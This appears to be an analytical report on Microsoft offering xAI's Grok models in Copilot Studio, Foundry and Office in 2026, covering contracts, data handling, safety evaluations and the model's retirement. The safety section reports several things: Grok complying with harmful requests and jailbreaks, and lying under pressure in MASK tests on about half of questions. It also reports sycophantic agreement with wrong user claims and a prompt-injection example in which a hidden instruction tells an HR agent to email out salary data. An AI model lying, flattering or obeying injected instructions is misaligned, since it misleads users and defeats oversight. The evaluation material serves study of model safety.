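An administrator could withdraw Grok by blocking xAI in the Microsoft 365 admin center or by turning off its models in the Power Platform admin center. According to Microsoft's instructions for Mistral, blocking a provider may take several hours to take full effect. That delay matters if an agent is giving employees harmful answers, so in that case it would have been better for the maker to switch the agent to another model as well, which makers can do at any time.

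If the maker did nothing, Copilot Studio would move the agent to another suitable internal model, meaning one not on the external list. If it found none, the agent would stop with an error until the maker chose a new model. Microsoft doesn't define "suitable", but elsewhere in its documentation it describes the default model as the fallback for any model that is off or unavailable, so an HR agent on Grok would most likely have moved to GPT-4.1.

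This fallback keeps the agent running, which is usually what a company wants. A new employee can still ask about insurance the morning after an administrator blocks xAI. But the maker wrote the agent's instructions and tool descriptions for Grok, and GPT-4.1 might follow them differently. The agent could word its request for the delivery address differently, skip a search it always ran with Grok, or call Order Laptop when, with Grok, it would have asked a question first.

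The change could also be easy to miss. The employee may notice nothing, and a maker who isn't working on the agent that week has little reason to look at the menu. Topedia's account of the same situation with Anthropic shows notices in the Power Platform admin center and Copilot Studio, but people see them only if they open one of the two. A careful administrator would therefore have warned the makers before withdrawing Grok, so that they could choose the replacement themselves and test it with employees' most common requests.

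## Where the data goes and whose contract applies

Microsoft customers could use Grok in three ways in 2026, each with a different arrangement for their data. From 19 February, xAI ran the model for Copilot Studio customers under xAI's terms. From 27 February, Microsoft sold and managed the same model in Microsoft Foundry. From September, xAI supplied Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint as a Microsoft subprocessor, so Microsoft's contract with the customer applied.

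### What fell away in Copilot Studio

In its notice of 19 February, Microsoft told administrators that Grok handled data outside Microsoft's "compliance and audit boundaries". Microsoft's Product Terms, Data Protection Addendum and data residency commitments did not apply to the use of xAI's models. xAI's terms of service and data processing addendum applied instead.

The Product Terms are the general rules for Microsoft's online services. The Data Protection Addendum covers what Microsoft may do with a company's files and what it owes the company after a breach. Microsoft's contract excluded the use of xAI's models, so xAI's equivalent terms applied to anything an agent sent to Grok. Microsoft's contract still covered the rest of Copilot Studio.

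Data residency commitments limit where Microsoft stores and processes data. The notice names only one, the EU Data Boundary, under which Microsoft commits to keeping European customers' data in the region. This is odd because the model is available only in the United States. Most American customers already had no such commitment, and Microsoft made no promise to them about where xAI would process their data.

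The limits of Microsoft's audits probably mattered more to an American bank. Microsoft's certificates and audit reports cover its own controls, so they would not have shown a regulator how the bank had checked xAI, the company reading its loan files. The bank would have needed evidence from xAI for that.

Customers may also have lost the protection of Microsoft's service level agreements, which are promises about availability, and its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against some copyright claims over AI output. Microsoft excluded both when it first offered Anthropic's models on similar terms in 2025. The notice about Grok mentions neither, but both are Microsoft's promises about its own services, so customers could not safely assume that they covered a model xAI ran under a separate contract.

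A company that had already vetted Microsoft therefore had to vet xAI as a second supplier, for an experimental model that Microsoft advised against using in production. None of this shows that xAI handled data badly.

Microsoft told customers that neither Anthropic's nor xAI's models had achieved FedRAMP in Copilot Studio. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Microsoft advised organisations that need FedRAMP to ask their authorising official whether they could use Anthropic's models, but gave no such advice about xAI's.

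The other exclusion concerned the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, the card industry's rules for protecting cardholder data. Microsoft described the standard as not applicable to either company's models for storing, processing or transmitting card data. In practice, this meant that card numbers should be kept away from the model. A travel desk agent on Grok could have compared hotels, but it should not have read an employee's card details from an email to book one.

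Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum already covered Anthropic when Microsoft published these exclusions, so a better contract with xAI would not have removed them by itself.

### The promise that xAI would not keep the data

Microsoft's launch post contains one assurance about data, Shastri's statement that customer data is "not retained or used to train xAI's models". This could mean that xAI keeps no customer data after the model responds, or only that it keeps none for training and might keep some for another purpose.

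The difference matters because providers that do not train on business customers' text commonly still keep it for a few weeks to investigate abuse. A company could be satisfied about training and still object to another firm storing its unannounced results for a month. The broader reading is more natural, and most administrators would have assumed it.

The next sentence of the post weakens the promise, because it puts the customer's dealings with xAI under xAI's own enterprise terms and data addendum. If xAI had kept the data, the customer would have had to rely on what those documents said about storage and deletion, not on a Microsoft product manager's summary of them. The notice to administrators does not repeat the promise, and Microsoft's instructions for choosing an external model refer makers to xAI's terms and data handling.

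Shastri may well have been right. Microsoft could have arranged for xAI to keep no data from Copilot Studio requests, whatever xAI did with other customers' requests. But that agreement would have been between Microsoft and xAI, and customers usually have trouble enforcing an agreement they are not party to.

xAI's later terms, from May and October, cannot settle the point either. What bound xAI in February was the edition in force then. A careful customer would have saved a copy on the day it accepted, and asked xAI to confirm in writing how long it kept requests and what exceptions it made for abuse checks and legal orders. Without that, the blog's sentence is best read as Microsoft's description of xAI's practice, and not as a right the customer held.

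### One confidential agreement, three routes

Suppose an American manufacturer has a draft agreement to buy a smaller competitor. Few people know about it, and a leak could raise the price or end the deal. The file is stored in the manufacturer's tenant, and someone wants to use Grok to work on it.

In Copilot Studio, a maker adds the agreement to an agent's knowledge, and an employee asks what happens if the seller misses the closing date. Microsoft's software finds the relevant passages and sends them to xAI with the question and the maker's instructions, so that the model can write an answer. The original file stays in Microsoft's cloud under Microsoft's contract, but after twenty questions xAI could have received most of the agreement in pieces.

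If someone then steals those passages, the manufacturer's claim is against xAI, under xAI's terms, if the theft was from xAI's systems, and against Microsoft if it was from the tenant. The manufacturer may not know where the theft happened, and each supplier would have a reason to suspect the other. The employee who asked the question may never have heard of xAI's terms, because the administrator and the maker accepted them.

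In Foundry, a developer at the manufacturer writes a program that sends the agreement to Grok. Microsoft lists the model in Foundry among those sold "Direct from Azure", which it describes as managed by Microsoft, under a single licence and with "no third-party dependencies". By that description, Microsoft processes the text, Microsoft's contract applies, and the manufacturer complains to Microsoft if something goes wrong. Because the listing is sales copy, the manufacturer's lawyers would need the Azure terms to learn how long Microsoft keeps a prompt and who may look at it.

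Going by the Foundry prices in buckleyPLANET's *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026), the stronger arrangement cost no more per token than xAI's own API. It did require more programming, which Copilot Studio is designed to help people avoid.

Microsoft also offered Grok under its own management in Foundry, where it had sold Grok 4.0 since September 2025, according to Moneypenny. So there was no general technical obstacle to Microsoft running xAI's models. Microsoft did not explain why Copilot Studio sent its requests to xAI instead.

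When a lawyer opens the agreement in Word and picks Grok from Copilot's menu, xAI's models process the text, but xAI is now a subprocessor for Microsoft. Microsoft's contracts allow subprocessors to use data only to provide the services it hired them for. Microsoft assesses a supplier's security and privacy controls before letting it handle customer data, and continues to check them afterwards. It also publishes a list of subprocessors, and customers can subscribe to changes.

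Here the manufacturer deals only with Microsoft. If xAI mishandles the agreement, Microsoft is responsible to the manufacturer under the Data Protection Addendum and can then pursue xAI under their own contract. This is a considerable advantage for a customer with no leverage over xAI.

The agreement might still be sent to the same place as in February. Subprocessor status determines who is responsible for the data, but not who hosts it. Microsoft's later arrangement with OpenAI, where OpenAI runs the infrastructure, suggests that xAI may well run the Grok models behind Word. If a company objects to xAI holding its documents at all, the September contract doesn't resolve that objection.

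| Route | Who processes the text sent to Grok | Contract for that text | Whom the customer holds to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, February 2026 | xAI | xAI's enterprise terms and data addendum | xAI |
| Microsoft Foundry, February 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft's Azure terms | Microsoft |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint, September 2026 | xAI, as Microsoft's subprocessor | Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum | Microsoft |

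The agreement could also reach Grok through xAI's own Word add-in, *Grok by SpaceXAI for Word*, which is available in Microsoft's marketplace. It opens a sidebar where an agent can search the web and rewrite paragraphs. The add-in is easy to mistake for the September release because the lawyer would be using Grok in Word either way. Microsoft's September commitments concern the Grok models inside Copilot, so the manufacturer would have to check the add-in's terms separately.

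### Anthropic and OpenAI

The same change of contract applied to Anthropic's Claude models before Grok arrived. On 24 September 2025, Microsoft added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot, beginning with Researcher, an agent that writes reports from several sources, and also made it available in Copilot Studio (Microsoft, 2025). Anthropic hosted the models outside Microsoft under its own commercial terms, and an administrator had to opt in.

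Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent firm that advises Microsoft's business customers, told them to read the contract terms carefully because Claude ran on Amazon's cloud and using it meant giving up many of the protections they had with OpenAI's models. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) made a similar comparison within Researcher, which had Microsoft's enterprise data protection when it ran without Anthropic's models.

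Some customers were confused. In Copilot at Work's *When your AI vendor asks you to click "I agree" on someone else's terms*, one contributor pointed out that the company had no agreement with OpenAI either, and asked what the difference was. Microsoft's contract covered OpenAI's models in Copilot, so customers didn't need a second one, while Anthropic's models came with their own contract.

Microsoft dropped that arrangement after fifteen weeks. On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, and Microsoft applied its Product Terms, Data Protection Addendum and Customer Copyright Commitment to Claude. It described the change as simpler for customers and better for compliance and security. European and British customers who had accepted Anthropic's terms had to opt in again.

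The change restored only some protections. Microsoft still excluded Claude from the EU Data Boundary and did not offer it in its government clouds. But an ordinary American company no longer needed to negotiate with Anthropic, or sue it, over a document the company had given to Copilot.

Microsoft announced Grok for Copilot Studio six weeks later, on the kind of terms it had just abandoned for Anthropic. It had described that change as an improvement, so it must have known the drawbacks of the earlier terms. One possible innocent explanation is that xAI had not yet passed the assessment Microsoft requires before a supplier can become a subprocessor. That would fit with Microsoft offering Grok as an experiment, but Microsoft did not give it as the reason.

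Microsoft had run OpenAI's models for Copilot on its own Azure infrastructure. In June 2026, it added OpenAI as a subprocessor for some Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio services. Berry (2026) explained in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* that this allowed OpenAI to handle customers' requests on its own infrastructure. The contract was still with Microsoft, even though some of the data moved to OpenAI's machines.

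According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the OpenAI-run models were off by default from 9 July and would turn on automatically 15 days later, on 24 July, unless an administrator opted out. Microsoft said the change would give customers new models faster. Berry noted that an administrator could turn off the new service and keep the Azure version, but that it was unclear how users would tell the two apart in the menu. Unlike Claude, the OpenAI-run models were inside the EU Data Boundary.

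A supplier's status can also vary between its models. *Anthropic Models in Microsoft Online Services*, a Microsoft help page, describes a group of preview models "with Data Retention" for which Anthropic is an independent data processor rather than a subprocessor, and Anthropic's own terms apply. These models are off by default everywhere, even where other Claude models are on. Similarly, xAI's status in Word may not apply to a Copilot Studio agent that uses Grok.

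### Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

Microsoft announced the third route on 12 September 2026, nearly seven months after the first, in a post titled *Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok*. *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Quintet, 2026) reported that Microsoft was starting with a preview to learn how customers used the models for everyday work. Microsoft had added xAI, by then trading as SpaceXAI, to its public list of subprocessors.

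The preview was open only to customers in Frontier, Microsoft's programme for early versions of Copilot features. Either a user or an organisation can enrol, and each user also needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence (Shintaku, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*). Grok was not available in Copilot's general chat.

Grok was off by default, and an administrator had to turn on a separate setting for it. Shintaku compared this setting to the switch for Claude as a subprocessor. However, Claude was on by default for most commercial customers outside Europe, and the OpenAI-run models turned on automatically after two weeks. Microsoft evidently still treated xAI differently from Anthropic and OpenAI after xAI became a subprocessor.

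During the preview, "Grok will not be available to Frontier customers" in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association or the United Kingdom, according to the post quoted in *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026). This was stricter than Microsoft's policy for Claude, which was off by default in those places but could be turned on by an administrator. Quickenden expected the phased release to start in the United States, so some eligible customers elsewhere may have had to wait.

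Once an administrator had allowed it, Grok appeared in a menu beside Auto, GPT and Claude. Under Auto, Copilot picks the model for each task, according to Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel*. If Auto can pick Grok, a lawyer could send the draft agreement to xAI's models without selecting Grok. A company that wanted Grok for marketing copy but not for legal work would then need to do more than ask its lawyers not to select it.

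Shintaku said that the Product Terms, the Data Protection Addendum and Microsoft's enterprise data protection all applied to Grok in these three applications. These are most of the protections that were missing in February. Quintet reported that, according to Microsoft, administrators would keep control over the data that xAI's models processed.

Accounts of Microsoft's plans differ a little. Windows Central expected general support to follow, and Shintaku said Microsoft intended to make the models more widely available. Quintet was more cautious, saying Microsoft would consider feedback, usage and how well the models fitted the product before deciding whether to extend them at all. Quintet's account is safer to plan around because it doesn't assume a wider release.

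### Whether the Copilot Studio terms changed

The September release did not change the terms for Copilot Studio. In a note under the announcement, Shintaku, whose blog covers Microsoft's public-sector business in California, warned readers not to confuse the release with an older Microsoft help page, "Connect to SpaceXAI models". That page, for people using Grok in Copilot Studio, did not treat xAI as a subprocessor, and Shintaku summarized it as "use at your own risk".

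Microsoft's documentation from June fits this account. It still listed xAI as an external provider for US tenants only, and described only Anthropic as a subprocessor. By September the help page's title used xAI's newer name, but according to Shintaku the same contract still applied.

Microsoft could change this through an arrangement it already uses. Its guidance on AI subprocessors, which covers all its online services, lists Copilot Studio as one of the products where such models may run, and Claude already runs there on that basis. In mid-November, buckleyPLANET still listed Copilot Studio among the places where Microsoft offered Grok, but mentioned no new terms for it.

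When a company tried Grok in an agent that spring, the passages the agent sent to xAI were covered by the terms the company's administrator and makers had accepted. Adding xAI to a list in September did not bring those passages under Microsoft's contract.

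## What the safety tests found

Microsoft tested Grok 4.1 Fast and found it less safe than the other models it had evaluated. The model was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Microsoft put this finding in its technical documentation but left it out of the launch post and the notice to administrators. The warning for Copilot Studio customers had no scores, so they couldn't tell how much worse Grok was. Most of the outside evidence also suggests that Grok is less safe than other models.

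### The assurance and the warning

Grok did badly in its evaluation. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's launch post, which promised only that every model is evaluated before rollout.

Microsoft describes the non-reasoning variant as "less aligned than other models evaluated" in its documentation on choosing an agent's model. "Aligned" here refers to how well a model avoids harmful content and resists jailbreaks, which is narrower than its usual meaning in AI research, that a model behaves as people intend. Microsoft also warns that Grok may produce explicit content more readily than other models, and that Microsoft's content safety systems may not cover every kind of harm it can produce.

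Microsoft was blunter with developers in its Foundry listing for the same variant, where it calls the model "less safe" and warns about hateful or unfair, sexual, and violent content, as well as content that glorifies self-harm. The maker of an HR agent would have wanted to know that too, since employees go to HR about harassment and mental health.

It is unclear when the warning first appeared in the Copilot Studio documentation. The version with the warning also lists Mistral Medium 3.5, so it dates from late May 2026 at the earliest, but Microsoft may have added the warning months before. The earliest dated statement of the finding appears to be in the Foundry announcement of 27 February, last updated on 4 March, where Moneypenny wrote that Microsoft's tests suggested Grok 4.1 Fast could be riskier than the other models it offered on Azure. The finding was public within two weeks of the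 launch, though it may not have been on the page that Copilot Studio makers were reading.

The launch post implies that Microsoft evaluated Grok before rollout. If so, it had some results by 19 February. It may have run more tests for Foundry in the following week. Microsoft had published the finding by 6 March, when it edited the launch post, but the edited post still has no warning.

On 19 February, Microsoft advised administrators to review their data governance, security and compliance requirements but did not mention the safety results. The notice linked to the page on choosing a model, which may not have had the warning yet. On another page, about external models, Microsoft told makers not to use these models in production, but cited slowdowns, timeouts and uncertain future support rather than safety.

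### What Microsoft's tests measure

Microsoft did not name the tests behind the Copilot Studio warning, but its guide to Foundry's model leaderboards describes the public safety tests it runs there. The main one, HarmBench, is a set of requests for harmful content in seven categories, including cybercrime, harassment, disinformation, and chemical and biological weapons. An automated grader judges each response, and the "attack success rate" is the share of requests for which the model produces the harmful content.

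Two other tests on the leaderboards measure safety less directly. ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises hateful sentences about 13 minority groups, including those that are hateful only by implication, but a model that recognises them all could still write one when asked. WMDP tests knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Correct answers count against the model, so a less capable model can look safer just because it knows less.

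Microsoft runs HarmBench with Foundry's content filters off, so the results are for the model alone. A finished agent with the filters on should produce less harmful content, but Microsoft doesn't say how much less for Grok.

It is also not entirely clear what Microsoft means by a jailbreak. In the Foundry listing, it refers customers to a chart that it says shows "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" for Grok. But according to Microsoft's guide, the HarmBench test on the leaderboards uses direct requests for harmful content, without any attack strategy. If the chart uses that test, it shows how often Grok complied with plain harmful requests. That would be worse for an ordinary company than a weakness to jailbreaks, because an employee wouldn't need any skill to get a harmful answer. Microsoft may also have run separate jailbreak tests, since its Copilot Studio warning mentions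 "safety and jailbreak benchmarks".

Without the scores, "less aligned" could mean that the model helps with 6% of harmful requests when another model helps with 5%, or that it helps with 60%. The word "significantly" in the Foundry listing suggests that the gap was not small, at least for jailbreaks. Microsoft also gave Foundry customers safety benchmark figures on the model's page, but the Copilot Studio warning does not mention them.

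Microsoft did not name the models it compared with Grok. In Foundry, it compared Grok with other models it had evaluated and sold directly through Azure. That group did not include Claude, since Microsoft says in a separate note that it has not evaluated the Anthropic models in Foundry. The Copilot Studio comparison may have included Claude, given the assurance about every model in that product, but the warning refers only to "other models". A maker choosing between Grok and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not tell whether Microsoft had compared the two.

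The Grok warning covers only some of the ways an agent can go wrong. AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents*, an outside survey of what companies disclose about their agents, records that Microsoft says it evaluated its Copilot agents for jailbreaks, harmful content and ungrounded content. Ungrounded content means statements that the agent's sources do not support, such as the wrong start date for an employee's health insurance. For most HR agents, this is a bigger everyday risk than hate speech, but the warning includes no result for it.

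### What xAI's model card covers

xAI published safety results for Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers the model in xAI's consumer apps, with the instructions xAI gives it there, and not the API model that Microsoft offered. (In the Foundry listing, Microsoft refers customers to a separate card for Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning, which is where they should look for figures on that exact variant.) The November results are still useful as a rough guide to the family. Lower is better on every row.

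| Test | What xAI counted | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat refusals | Harmful requests the model answered | 7% | 5% |
| AgentHarm | Malicious tasks, such as fraud, that the model attempted with tools | 14% | 4% |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks through instructions hidden in material an agent reads | 5% | 1% |
| MASK | Questions on which the model lied under pressure | 49% | 46% |
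| Sycophancy | Cases where the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion | 19% | 23% |

On the first three rows, Grok 4.1 looks fairly safe. If someone hid an instruction in an HR document to email out salary data, the non-reasoning version would obey about one time in a hundred, assuming the attack was like those in AgentDojo. The non-reasoning version also did better than the reasoning version on all three rows, so a model without reasoning isn't necessarily less safe just because it is less capable.

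The results in the last two rows, for lying and sycophancy, are much worse. In MASK, which xAI ran with 1,000 questions, testers give the model a reason to lie, then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. They count a lie only when the model has a consistent belief and its first answer contradicts it. Grok 4.1 lied on nearly half the questions in both modes, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Sycophancy rose even more, from 7% in Grok 4 to 23% in Grok 4.1 without reasoning. xAI wrote that its training reduced both problems. That may be true compared with a version of Grok 4.1 without that training, but the released model did worse than Grok 4 on both.

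Sycophancy could easily cause trouble in an ordinary agent. A new employee might write, "I think my insurance starts on my first day, but I'm not sure." A sycophantic model may agree, even if the policy it just retrieved gives a later date. Content filters would not catch this, because nothing in the answer is offensive.

xAI's low rates of answering harmful requests are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's warning, but several differences in testing may explain this. The two companies tested different models, and xAI used its own set of requests, its own instructions and another AI model as the grader. xAI also admitted that its earlier cards had mistakenly reported results only for the English requests, although the set covers six languages. This error probably affects the 0% rate of harmful answers that Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists for the previous Fast model, since xAI had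 tested that model with the same set.

That earlier Fast model also lied more often without reasoning (on 63% of questions) than with it (47%), whereas Grok 4.1 lied slightly less often without it. Results vary just as much between releases. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported rates of 30% on AgentHarm and 33% on AgentDojo for the later model, both far higher than for Grok 4.1. One Grok model's card is therefore not a reliable guide to the safety of another.

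### What independent researchers found

The most relevant outside test was published in January 2026, a month before Microsoft's announcement. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Grok 4.1 Fast and four other language models. Most of the researchers were at Fudan University in Shanghai. They ran four kinds of text test: established safety benchmarks, known jailbreak attacks, requests in 18 languages, and compliance with rules and guidelines including the EU's AI Act. A higher score means a safer model.

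| Model | Standard benchmarks | Jailbreak attacks | 18 languages | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% | 77.50% | 90.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% | 67.00% | 73.54% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% | 33.42% | 64.00% | 77.11% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | 31.43% | 51.75% | 64.58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% | 45.97% | 45.97% |

Grok came last on three of the four tests, and by a wide margin on the standard benchmarks. Ma and colleagues called it a "Guardrail-Light Instruction Follower" and concluded that its safety was weak even under ordinary conditions. This supports Microsoft's finding about harmful content.

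Microsoft found that Grok did worse than other models on jailbreaks, but in Ma and colleagues' tests it came second of five under attack, behind only GPT-5.2. Their own description of Grok as last or near-last on every test doesn't match that figure. The attacks lowered every model's score, and Grok's fell less than the others', partly because it started lower. Microsoft's results may differ because the two sets of tests used different attacks or comparison models. Microsoft's figures may also be for plain harmful requests, which Grok handled badly in both sets of tests.

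There are other reasons to treat these results with caution. The scores for languages and compliance are both exactly 45.97%, which may be a coincidence but could well be a copying error. The summary of results also doesn't specify which variant of Grok 4.1 Fast was tested. The model scored about 68% on image tests, but that isn't relevant to Copilot Studio, where it is text-only.

Earlier tests of the larger Grok 4 had given similar results. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores as of November 2025 from HELM Safety, a set of five safety tests run by Stanford University. On one of them, HarmBench, Grok 4 scored 0.40 out of 1, against 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Like most models, Grok 4 did very well on the other four tests, so its average was a respectable 0.84, and a customer who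 saw only that figure would have missed its main weakness.

Another Stanford benchmark, AIR, covers a wider range of risks, including legal and social ones. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports that Grok 4 also had the lowest score of the eight models listed there, at 0.40, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In August 2026, after Microsoft's launch, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found many jailbreaks that worked across a whole category of harmful requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

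None of these tests used the non-reasoning variant inside Copilot Studio. But different teams using different methods found that Grok models complied with harmful requests more often than the leading American alternatives. Microsoft left out the numbers, but its finding is very likely right about the direction.

### Which safeguards change what the model writes

Microsoft put different safeguards around Grok in each product. Some can change what the model writes or block harmful text. Others only affect who uses the model and who is responsible for the results.

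| Route | Safeguard | Effect on what a user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Safety prompt that customers cannot disable | Can change the model's answer |
| Foundry | Azure AI Content Safety | Can block harmful text |
| Copilot Studio | Microsoft's content safety systems | Can block harmful text |
| Copilot Studio | Experimental label | None |
| Copilot Studio | Administrator's switch | None once Grok is on |
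| Copilot Studio | Two sets of conduct rules | None directly |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Microsoft's system prompts | Can change the model's answer |

A safety prompt is text that tells a model how to behave, and the model reads it along with each request. It can make a real difference because a model's answer depends on all the text it is given. But the model still has to follow the prompt, and a jailbreak works by getting a model to ignore its rules, so the prompt is likely to help more with careless requests than with determined ones. According to Microsoft's listing for the reasoning variant, customers must not try to bypass the safety prompt.

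Azure AI Content Safety is separate software that checks text and can block it. Microsoft was inconsistent about whether Foundry customers had to use it with Grok. Moneypenny wrote that they "should", but in the listing for the non-reasoning variant, Microsoft requires both the software and safety instructions that customers write themselves. Microsoft also warns there that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

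One reason is that the filters cover only some kinds of harm. Microsoft's leaderboard guide says Foundry's default filters cover violence, self-harm, sexual content, and hate and unfairness, but do not target cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical security. If Grok helped someone write malicious software in polite technical language, those filters might not block it. Microsoft may have had this gap in mind when it warned Copilot Studio customers about harms its systems might not cover, although it gave no examples.

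Microsoft described the compulsory safety prompt as part of its own deployment of Grok, meaning the one in Foundry. xAI ran the model for Copilot Studio, and Microsoft's warning there does not mention such a prompt. Careful makers would have written safety instructions for their own agents. But makers don't have to be programmers, so it is odd that Microsoft publicly promised this protection only to developers.

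The experimental label and the administrator's switch reduced the number of people who could come across Grok, but they did not change its answers once a company had turned it on. The conduct rules offered even less protection. Customers had to follow Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct and xAI's enterprise terms, including its acceptable use policy. Such rules may deter an employee from asking for something vile, and they let the suppliers act against a customer that allows it, but they cannot protect an employee who asks an innocent question and gets a harmful answer.

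Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* reports that the newer Grok models in Word, Excel and PowerPoint run under Microsoft's system prompts and enterprise guardrails. Windows Central expected professional answers without the irreverent style Grok is known for on X. However, a model that sounds professional can still be unsafe, for example by helping someone commit fraud.

### Grok's record before the launch

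Microsoft had reasons to be careful with Grok well before February 2026. In May 2025, the public chatbot denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

In July, the chatbot praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic comments on X. PolitiFact reported that xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions the weekend before, telling it to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. According to buckleyPLANET, xAI blamed a flawed code update, deleted posts, temporarily disabled the chatbot and revised the instructions.

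Days later, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Such reports were standard practice at other leading AI companies. xAI published one for Grok 4 in August.

The Hitler posts alarmed people at Microsoft, which was about to offer Grok 4 in Foundry. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025, The Verge) reported that Microsoft had spent July red teaming the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses. One source described some of the early results as "very ugly". Microsoft then planned a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch. Warren relied on anonymous sources, and Microsoft declined to comment on the record.

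Microsoft had moved faster with the earlier Grok 3 models. According to Warren, Nadella had pushed to get them into Foundry in time for the company's developer conference that May. The caution over Grok 4 lasted longer than Warren's article might suggest. Microsoft brought the model to Foundry in September but did not make it generally available until 27 February 2026, after it had already added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio. It had evidently decided to restrict a Grok model with a poor safety result rather than refuse it.

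The public Grok chatbot had problems again in November 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.1 Fast to developers. It was giving absurdly flattering answers about Musk, who blamed users for manipulating it. VentureBeat noted that Musk had not said whether the API versions of Grok 4.1 Fast differed meaningfully from the version that gave those answers.

The most serious scandal began in late 2025, when people used Grok's image tools to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. Ofcom (the British communications regulator), the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations, according to buckleyPLANET, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. X at first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers.

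The model in Copilot Studio could not generate images, so the image scandal is not evidence about its behaviour. Microsoft's warning about explicit content refers to text. The chatbot incidents are not direct evidence, because xAI's instructions for the public chatbot played a large part in at least two of them, and Copilot Studio agents follow different instructions.

The incidents are some evidence of how careful xAI was as a supplier. It changed its chatbot's instructions without catching the effects, and it released a major model before publishing any safety results. xAI's care mattered more in Copilot Studio than in Foundry, because xAI ran the model for Copilot Studio customers.

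### Whether Microsoft should have released it

Microsoft could reasonably argue that companies can decide for themselves. Grok was off by default, hard to turn on and suitable for plenty of low-risk work, such as sorting an internal travel desk's requests. A company that wanted Grok could have bought it directly from xAI, without Microsoft's filters and administrative controls. Microsoft also deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering finding about a model it was offering, which suppliers do not often do.

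But people who accept a risk should know what it is, and here they were poorly informed. The administrator's notice covered contracts but not safety. The maker might have seen the warning, but could not tell from it whether Grok was slightly or much worse. An employee using the finished agent would probably have seen neither. Microsoft advised customers to run their own evaluations, which is sensible, but few HR departments can repeat tests that Microsoft had already done and could have published.

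The benefit to customers was also small. Copilot Studio already had fast general models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, Microsoft charged the same basic rates for all of them, and the Grok variant it chose was mediocre at support tasks. It is hard to think of a job that needed this model enough to justify accepting a known safety problem. This is the best argument for withholding it, and it would apply even if Grok's safety scores were only moderately bad.

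In Foundry, however, Microsoft eventually listed the same variant as "generally available", its label for finished products, while calling it less safe than the alternatives. So Microsoft did not think the safety finding alone ruled out production use, as long as customers applied safeguards and ran their own tests. In Copilot Studio, it advised against production use but still let makers publish agents that ran on Grok.

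On balance, a restricted trial was defensible, but Microsoft should have limited it to testing. It could have stopped makers from publishing agents that ran on Grok, added the safety prompt it used in Foundry, and included the finding and its scores in the notice to administrators. Companies could still have tried the model, and no employee would have had to rely on an agent when only its maker had been warned of the risks.

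## How the model was retired in May 2026

xAI retired Grok 4.1 Fast from its API at noon Pacific time on 15 May 2026. That was 85 days after Microsoft had added the model to Copilot Studio, and less than six months after xAI had released it to developers. From then on, xAI answered requests for the old model with Grok 4.3, which is newer and more expensive. Microsoft does not appear to have told Copilot Studio customers about the change, so it is unknown which model their agents used afterwards.

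### Ten days' notice

xAI sent developers its notice on the night of 5 May, a little under ten days before the deadline. The notice covered eight models, including both variants of Grok 4.1 Fast. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes the original wording, which was that after 15 May requests to these models "will no longer work".

A user called xlr8harder, from a project named SpeechMap, had switched to Grok 4.1 Fast only in March. The user complained of having spent time and money on the switch, only to lose the model with no fast, cheap replacement, and wrote, "I will never depend on one of your products again."

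xAI said it was retiring the models to focus on its newest generation. Willison wondered about another reason. The morning after the notice, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres, and xAI might have been running the older models there. The timing is suggestive, but Willison left it as a question. Musk's explanation of the deal was that xAI had already moved its training to a second data centre, which doesn't settle where the older models ran.

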